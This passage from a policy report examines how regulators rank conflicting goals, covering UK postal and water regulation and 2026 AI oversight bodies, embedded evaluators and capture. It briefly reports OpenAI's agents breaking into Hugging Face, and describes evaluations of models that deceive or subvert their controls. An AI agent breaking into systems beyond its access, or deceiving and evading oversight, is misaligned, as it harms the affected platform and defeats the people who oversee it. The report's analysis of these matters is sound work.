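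Ofcom's regulation of the postal service shows that ranking goals may not resolve the conflict between them. Ofcom must put the universal service ahead of its general duties, yet during the year it reduced Royal Mail's delivery obligations, which it expects to save the company between £250 million and £425 million a year. It also fined Royal Mail £21 million for missing delivery targets. Ofcom argues that falling letter volumes made the change necessary. Because Ofcom must also consider whether the service is financially sustainable, it can reduce the service to preserve it. Ranking the universal service first protects it from other goals but does not determine how many deliveries the public should give up to keep it solvent.

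Ofcom has also adopted a kind of priority statement of its own in its regulatory principles, which commit it to "a bias against intervention" and a willingness to act promptly when required. Firms therefore know where the burden of proof lies, though Ofcom could change the principle without asking Parliament.

Ministers can separately direct Ofcom by issuing a statement of strategic priorities for telecoms, radio frequencies and post. Ofcom then has 40 days, unless ministers allow longer, to explain in writing what it will do in response, and it must publish a review of its actions every year. This duty to explain works better than the one on conflicts in one respect, because the minister's statement triggers it and Ofcom cannot decide that no explanation is due.

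### Ofwat's long list of duties

Ofwat, which limits water companies' prices in England and Wales, has four main duties. It must protect consumers, see that companies carry out their functions, make sure efficient companies can finance those functions, and promote the long-term resilience of water and sewerage systems. The law ranks these four above further duties on matters such as efficiency and sustainable development, but it doesn't rank them against each other. They conflict whenever better pipes require higher bills.

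Ofwat's decisions on bills varied widely under this mandate. It cut average bills by 12% before inflation for 2020 to 2025, then allowed them to rise by 36% before inflation over the next five years to pay for much more investment. New environmental laws, higher interest rates and public anger over sewage explain part of the change, so the change doesn't prove that Ofwat reversed its priorities. But the list of main duties was the same in both periods and could justify either decision.

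A House of Lords committee concluded in 2023 that Ofwat had kept bills low at the expense of investment, and that the government had given it too little guidance on the trade-off. In April 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that companies were replacing the water network so slowly that renewing all of it would take 700 years. It also found that regulators did not understand the condition of companies' assets well. Multitask theory would predict this result, because households' monthly bills are easier to observe than the decay of pipes.

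Public anger over sewage and the near-collapse of Thames Water, the largest water company, led the government to set up the Independent Water Commission under Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Its *Final Report* (2025), published on 21 July, recommended a single regulator for England to replace Ofwat and the Drinking Water Inspectorate and take over the water work of two environmental agencies. It also called for a national water strategy looking at least 25 years ahead, so that ministers would set the direction, which the regulator had often had to guess.

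On duties, the commission recommended "constrained discretion", a term used in central banking. The law firm CMS describes this as relaxing a complex set of statutory duties to give the regulator more flexibility. The commission's diagnosis therefore differs from the usual complaint that unranked goals leave officials too much freedom. Each duty on a long list can become a ground for challenge, and staff may follow procedures that cover every duty instead of using their judgement about a particular company. A shorter list would help with that, but the regulator would still have to decide how much resilience is worth a higher bill, unless ministers' strategy settled the question.

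Disputes between Ofwat and the Environment Agency over cost and pollution used to be at least partly visible because the two bodies had separate leaders. The merged regulator can settle them in an internal meeting. As with Carrigan's model, this may improve coordination, but the new body will have a greater need than either of its predecessors for a priority statement or a duty to explain.

On the day the commission's report was published, Environment Secretary Steve Reed accepted five recommendations and confirmed that Ofwat would be abolished, according to CMS's *A change in course for the water industry*. He promised a white paper in the autumn and then a bill within the current Parliament. The white paper did not appear until January 2026, and it kept the plan for a single regulator. Ofwat keeps its powers until legislation replaces it. *Water reform*, a comment by Gill and Haile for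 the Institute for Government, a think tank, calls the commission's 88 recommendations ambitious and warns that they will be hard to achieve. The new regulator will have to win the trust of companies, investors and the public at the same time, and those groups disagree about bills.

### A general duty to consider growth

A 2015 law also requires many British regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" and to act only where action is needed and proportionate. Ministers extended this duty to Ofcom, Ofwat and the energy regulator, Ofgem, in 2024. The duty is weaker than the financial regulators' secondary objective, because a regulator that has genuinely considered growth may decide against it. According to official guidance, the duty does not automatically take precedence over a regulator's other duties.

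The guidance gives regulators a new goal without specifying how much weight it should have. In *Who watches the watchdogs?*, published in February 2024, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee had criticised governments for repeatedly adding objectives to regulators' mandates, often without saying how to balance them. The committee wanted ministers to give clearer guidance on priorities and take responsibility for essentially political choices, while leaving individual decisions to the regulators. The extended growth duty took effect three months after the report was published.

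Ofcom's latest annual report shows how hard it is to tell whether such a duty changes anything. Ofcom classified 75 major statements from the year by their effect on regulation:

| Effect on regulation | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New or increased | 13 | 17% |
| Mixed, unchanged or continuing | 56 | 75% |
| Reduced | 5 | 7% |
| Streamlined or shared with industry | 1 | 1% |

More statements added rules than removed them, but this count is a limited measure of the growth duty's effect. Ten of the 13 statements with new or increased regulation concerned broadcasting or online safety, where recent laws had given Ofcom new duties. The count also gives a small change to radio licences the same weight as a national reform. Ofcom put its review of the postal service in the "mixed" category, so the largest concession to a company, with savings of up to £425 million a year, is not counted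 as a reduction.

Ministers have more forceful ways to influence regulators than the duty. In December 2024 the prime minister and two colleagues wrote to regulators asking for ideas to promote growth. The following month the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, because it wanted more emphasis on growth. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, was a former head of Amazon in Britain. This redirected the authority politically without changing its legal duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and critics suspected that large technology companies would gain. Other regulators could infer which goal ministers were watching, much as officials do in Tirole's model.

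### What testimony and audits can establish

The inquiries are good evidence that British regulators face a forum in Bovens's sense. Ofcom reports that it appeared before 18 select committees and all-party groups in one year. The Lords committee on financial regulation obtained written replies from the Treasury and the FCA, disputed the Treasury's reply and then took the matter to a debate. A committee can therefore keep pursuing a question for nearly two years. But it cannot dismiss a regulator or change its mandate, so the consequences depend on ministers, who may already be parties to the dispute.

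Interested groups can also hold a regulator to a stated goal. The champion that UK Finance proposed would have made regulators answer for the growth goal in particular. If a regulator had to justify every cautious decision to the champion, and nobody pressed it as hard on its primary goals, it could end up treating the secondary goal as more important. It would then be more accountable, but also easier for the industry to influence.

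Firms have useful knowledge. They know how long the FCA takes to approve an application and what the delay costs, and other people can check many of their figures. The trouble is that witnesses do not appear in proportion to what is at stake. Suppose that relaxing a rule would save ten banks £20 million each and cost 20 million customers £15 each:

10 × £20 million = £200 million gained

20 million × £15 = £300 million lost

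The change would do more harm than good, but every bank has a reason to send a witness and no customer does. A consumer group can speak for the customers if somebody funds it. Even then, the banks can say how much money they are losing now, while the group has to predict future losses.

Regulators and politicians also have a stake in how failures are explained. An agency that has failed may prefer to blame a confusing mandate rather than its own judgement, and a minister may prefer to blame the agency. Some water companies said Ofwat had kept bills too low to fund the investment they needed, while campaigners said it had let the same companies pay dividends as their debts grew. Both may be partly right, but neither criticism shows what Ofwat would have done if its duties had been ranked.

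Auditors depend less on such accounts because they can examine a regulator's records and compare its forecasts with what happened. In 2016 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, drawing on the National Audit Office's work, reported that water companies had gained at least £1.2 billion between 2010 and 2015 because Ofwat had overestimated their borrowing and tax costs. The committee did not need a witness to concede that Ofwat had been too generous. The finding complicates the claim that Ofwat always favoured low bills, but it does not prove capture, because an honest forecasting error would have produced the same gain when interest rates fell unexpectedly.

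The law forbids the National Audit Office to question the merits of policy objectives. It can report that a regulator neglected resilience, but not that resilience should have come before lower bills. A published ranking of objectives would give it a standard that Parliament or ministers had already approved. A simpler check is possible for Ofcom. The office could collect every important decision of the past five years, ask independent readers in which ones the interests of citizens and consumers conflicted, and count how many of those came with the statement the Act requires. *Who watches the watchdogs?*, a Lords committee report, proposed a new Office for Regulatory Performance to help Parliament with such scrutiny across all regulators.

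## How AI oversight bodies have acted under pressure

In 2026 several AI oversight bodies came under pressure from governments, developers or deadlines. A statement of priorities would have made some of their decisions easier to challenge, but they would still have been short of staff, money and information.

### The American centre and the White House

The American centre at NIST receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published on 8 November. The centre also had no permanent head, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three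 months* (2026).

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information, a news website, about a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. These accounts come from unnamed officials, but they describe the same shift in who directs the centre.

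Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House will politicise decisions about dangers such as bioweapons, and that the centre's findings will be softened to please technology companies. Others think that working closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit, because a centre with no permanent head and a small budget would struggle to argue with a large developer. But access to the president helps most when he likes the centre's findings. If a finding embarrassed him, staff who reported to his office would have more trouble publishing it.

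The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The halt was either partial or temporary. NIST's own list of the centre's work includes assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2, released in June, and GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. It also includes new guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it. The guidance and the draft both use the term "super intelligence", so NIST must have issued or edited them after Trump's September order. The entries have no dates, so some may have appeared after the Associated Press published its story.

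NIST's list also includes an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. If the centre published these three assessments while withholding reports on American models, its choices would fit its mandate to assess foreign systems and protect American firms from foreign regulation. The choices would also have an innocent explanation, since anyone can download and test the three Chinese models without permission, whereas American companies share unreleased models under voluntary agreements that may limit what the centre can publish.

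A rule requiring the centre to publish severe findings, whoever built the model, would help to distinguish these explanations, because the centre would have to cite any agreement that prevented publication. A deadline would help even more. If the centre had to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing each test, or explain why it hadn't, Congress would have noticed a halt within about two months. Neither rule would have filled the vacant post, and the Commerce Secretary could have withdrawn both as easily as he created the centre.

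### Capture or political redirection

The evidence about the American centre points to political redirection more than capture, which requires deliberate action by the industry. The officials who spoke to reporters described decisions by the White House and the Commerce Secretary, and none said a developer had asked for a report to be withheld.

At least one large developer, OpenAI, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since a well-funded federal tester could weaken the case for stricter state laws, but its request does not fit the simple view that companies try to keep their overseer underfunded.

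The government may also defer to companies without any pressure from them. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check compliance. A White House official said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that frontier companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". A government that asks companies what they want is already giving their preferences high priority. To show capture, an investigator would still need evidence that the companies caused this deference, such as messages or meeting notes.

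This distinction affects which remedy would work. Stricter rules on gifts, jobs and meetings with developers would not have stopped the White House from changing the centre's reporting line. A statute that fixed the centre's place in government and required it to publish its findings might have prevented the move, or would at least have forced the president to seek a change in the law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

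In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Companies also signed a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic carried out its promise first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it said that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gave a six-person team from METR access to that information, along with company equipment and internal tools, so that METR could publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the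 team to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The terms differ considerably between evaluators:

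| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Training, tests and internal use of models, within agreed rules | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Stated length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Company's control over reports | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |
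| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | The conditions and limitations of its work | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The agreement between OpenAI and Transluce, a non-profit, is the most fully described. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation by models. They will see the models' unedited written reasoning, including that of at least one model used only inside the company. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI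 Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) similarly found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord but not the earlier pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of Apollo's own agreement. Under that agreement, six people will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.

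These contracts in effect contain priority statements, because they settle some conflicts before anyone knows what the evaluators will find. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models puts OpenAI's confidentiality above public legibility. In the invented case of the water plant, the institute found the flaw ten days before release. If a model awaiting release counts as internal-only, an evaluator under Transluce's terms could not publish either the full or the redacted report before launch, so the developer would get the delay it wanted without pressuring anyone.

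The terms are still better for accountability than a private understanding, because Transluce published them and readers know what its report cannot contain. Transluce has also promised to tell readers what access OpenAI refused. These disclosures work like a duty to explain conflicts, except that the evaluator has to explain restrictions the developer imposed.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

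The first important test of Anthropic's redaction rights came within weeks, on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration.

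According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

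Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later, refusing to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

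Anthropic explained how it had settled the conflict, as a duty to explain would require, but the committee could not judge the decision from that explanation. Secrecy may reduce risk if the details would help less careful developers move faster. It also protects Anthropic's commercial position, as acknowledged in the letter. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

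Adopting a priority statement would not have let METR release the evidence. METR already calls accurate and impartial assessments of companies its "highest priority", which is a simple priority statement for one kind of work, and it honoured that priority by disclosing that material had been redacted. The access agreement would have had to change. For instance, it could require the parties to show the evidence behind every main conclusion to the British AI Security Institute, in confidence. Anthropic already works with the institute, so this would ensure a minimum level of public legibility without giving trade secrets to rivals.

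Redactions do more harm in AI safety than in a financial audit, where the auditor applies established rules and readers know roughly what approval means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that evidence about risk should be public because researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they cannot examine.

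### Personal ties and money

Critics of METR say its staff are too close to AI companies, which might make them lenient, and too close to effective altruism, which might make them exaggerate danger. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it includes many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

Curi gives examples of ties to AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. People in the field told Curi that AI research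 has always been a small community and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

Gyges (2026) argues in the blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would usually have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

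METR's published conclusions suggest that it does not always give way to pressure. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was milder. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR criticised Anthropic in public but declined to call its models highly dangerous, which counts somewhat against both accusations. However, readers cannot see any criticism that METR withheld, and Gyges's point about revocable access holds however honest the staff are.

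METR is funded mainly by donations, but refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its funders. METR accepts what it calls significant free use of developers' models. This costs the companies little but saves METR a lot, so it creates some dependence. METR's ties to governments could also matter if it had to evaluate a model that one of them wanted to promote.

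Private evaluation is far better funded than the American centre. In August 2026 METR reported that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times the centre's annual allocation, though the money may have to last several years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Each company's investment would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times the centre's allocation.

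Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out. A month later, Anthropic listed independence among the things evaluators need, including financial independence from the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Like an agency that both promotes and polices an industry, it has a reason to prefer findings that encourage customers. A priority statement wouldn't change who pays Accenture's evaluators, but it would at least tell them which interest their managers had promised to put first.

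### A neutral clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and assign auditors. Developers that chose to join would pay fees into a common system to support these auditors. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

Suppose that there are five accredited auditors and one of them is lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient one every time. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the developer has a one-in-five chance of getting the lenient one for any single audit, and the chance of getting it three times in a row is:

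(1/5)³ = 0.8%

Under random assignment, auditors also can't win more work from a developer by being lenient. This protects against capture more directly than a ranking of goals would, since it works even if auditors care mainly about money.

The voluntary fee is a weakness, because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Buyers, insurers or a law could put pressure on developers to join. Political interference is a harder problem. The federation proposes the clearinghouse partly because it expects partisan influence on federal agencies to grow, but officials open to that influence could end up overseeing the auditing firms. A minister who disliked an auditor's findings could press for it to lose its accreditation. Published criteria for accrediting, assigning and removing auditors would make such interference easier to see, so a priority statement could usefully support them.

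### Who writes the European standards

JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards, faces less visible pressure because companies openly take part in its work. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 committee members. Of these, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

Companies have legitimate reasons to take part, since they know how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards. They can also pay employees to attend years of technical meetings, which few charities can afford. The membership figures show that industry has an opportunity to shape the standards, but they don't establish that it has captured them. Researchers could look for capture by comparing successive drafts with the comments that led to each change.

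The committee also missed its deadline of April 2025, which the European Commission had set in May 2023. In October 2025 the two parent organisations, CEN and CENELEC, took exceptional measures to speed up the work. They let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed publication without a final formal vote if national bodies had approved the draft at an earlier stage. This put speed ahead of wide participation, although Article 40 of the AI Act does not rank the two. Smaller groups may be more efficient, but they make it harder for an underfunded consumer organisation to influence the final text.

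In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest, largely because the standards and other support for companies were not ready. The delay would spare developers the cost of complying without clear instructions, but people affected by the systems would wait longer for protection. Companies with many seats on a standards committee could benefit from its slowness, though people with different interests would be expected to take a long time to agree on new technical rules anyway.

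The AI Act already set a partial priority for this situation. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own common specifications if standards are late, but does not require it to, and the Commission proposed a postponement instead. A firmer rule, such as requiring temporary specifications six months after a missed deadline, would have put protection ahead of waiting for consensus. It would have changed the outcome only if the Commission had enough technical staff to write the specifications.

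### What studies of capture have found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States and how industry tries to bring them about. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. The third outcome could occur if industry influenced how an oversight body ranked its goals.

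The table lists the channels of influence that the experts mentioned most often. The interviews did not cover what a published ranking could do, so the final column is an inference.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | Likely effect of a published ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 | Could keep a listed goal from disappearing, but not decide which problems get attention |
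| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 | Gives staff a reason to refuse requests that reverse the order |
| Influence over academic research | 10 | None |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 | None if officials never see the evidence |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 | Little |
| Influence over the media | 7 | None |

These numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Seventeen people can also share mistaken impressions, especially in a small policy community. The interviews are most useful as a list of mechanisms to investigate, and a ranking would directly help with only one of the six mechanisms.

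Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this list using documents. US agencies must usually invite public comments before they make a rule, and some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenters.

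After adjusting for comment length, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. All the groups cited their own work, but a few organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

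The study measured what people submitted but not how agencies responded. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study they cite examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues also excluded 10,452 comments with attachments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. Companies can also use channels that leave less of a public record, such as private meetings or control over access to a model.

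Officials often need information that only companies have. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this gap, together with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, makes AI regulation especially prone to capture, because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant firms for expertise. The redacted METR report is an example of the gap, though not of capture. The FAA similarly lacked information about Boeing's MCAS software, even though its mandate put safety first.

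*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups outside the AI industry whose interests AI threatens, such as schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, could also lobby a central regulator. A hospital association might describe a rule against a competing AI service as a safety measure. If the regulator ranked safety first, this argument would be more persuasive, so the regulator's staff would need good evidence of danger before they applied the ranking.

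Recruitment can also weaken an oversight body's independence, which ranking its priorities cannot prevent. Evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for developers or hope to. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which limit moves between developers and assessors. Longer periods would protect independence better but would also discourage some of the few qualified candidates. An oversight body could partly make up for this by training its own specialists and paying them enough to stay, which would be difficult for the American centre on $10 million a year.
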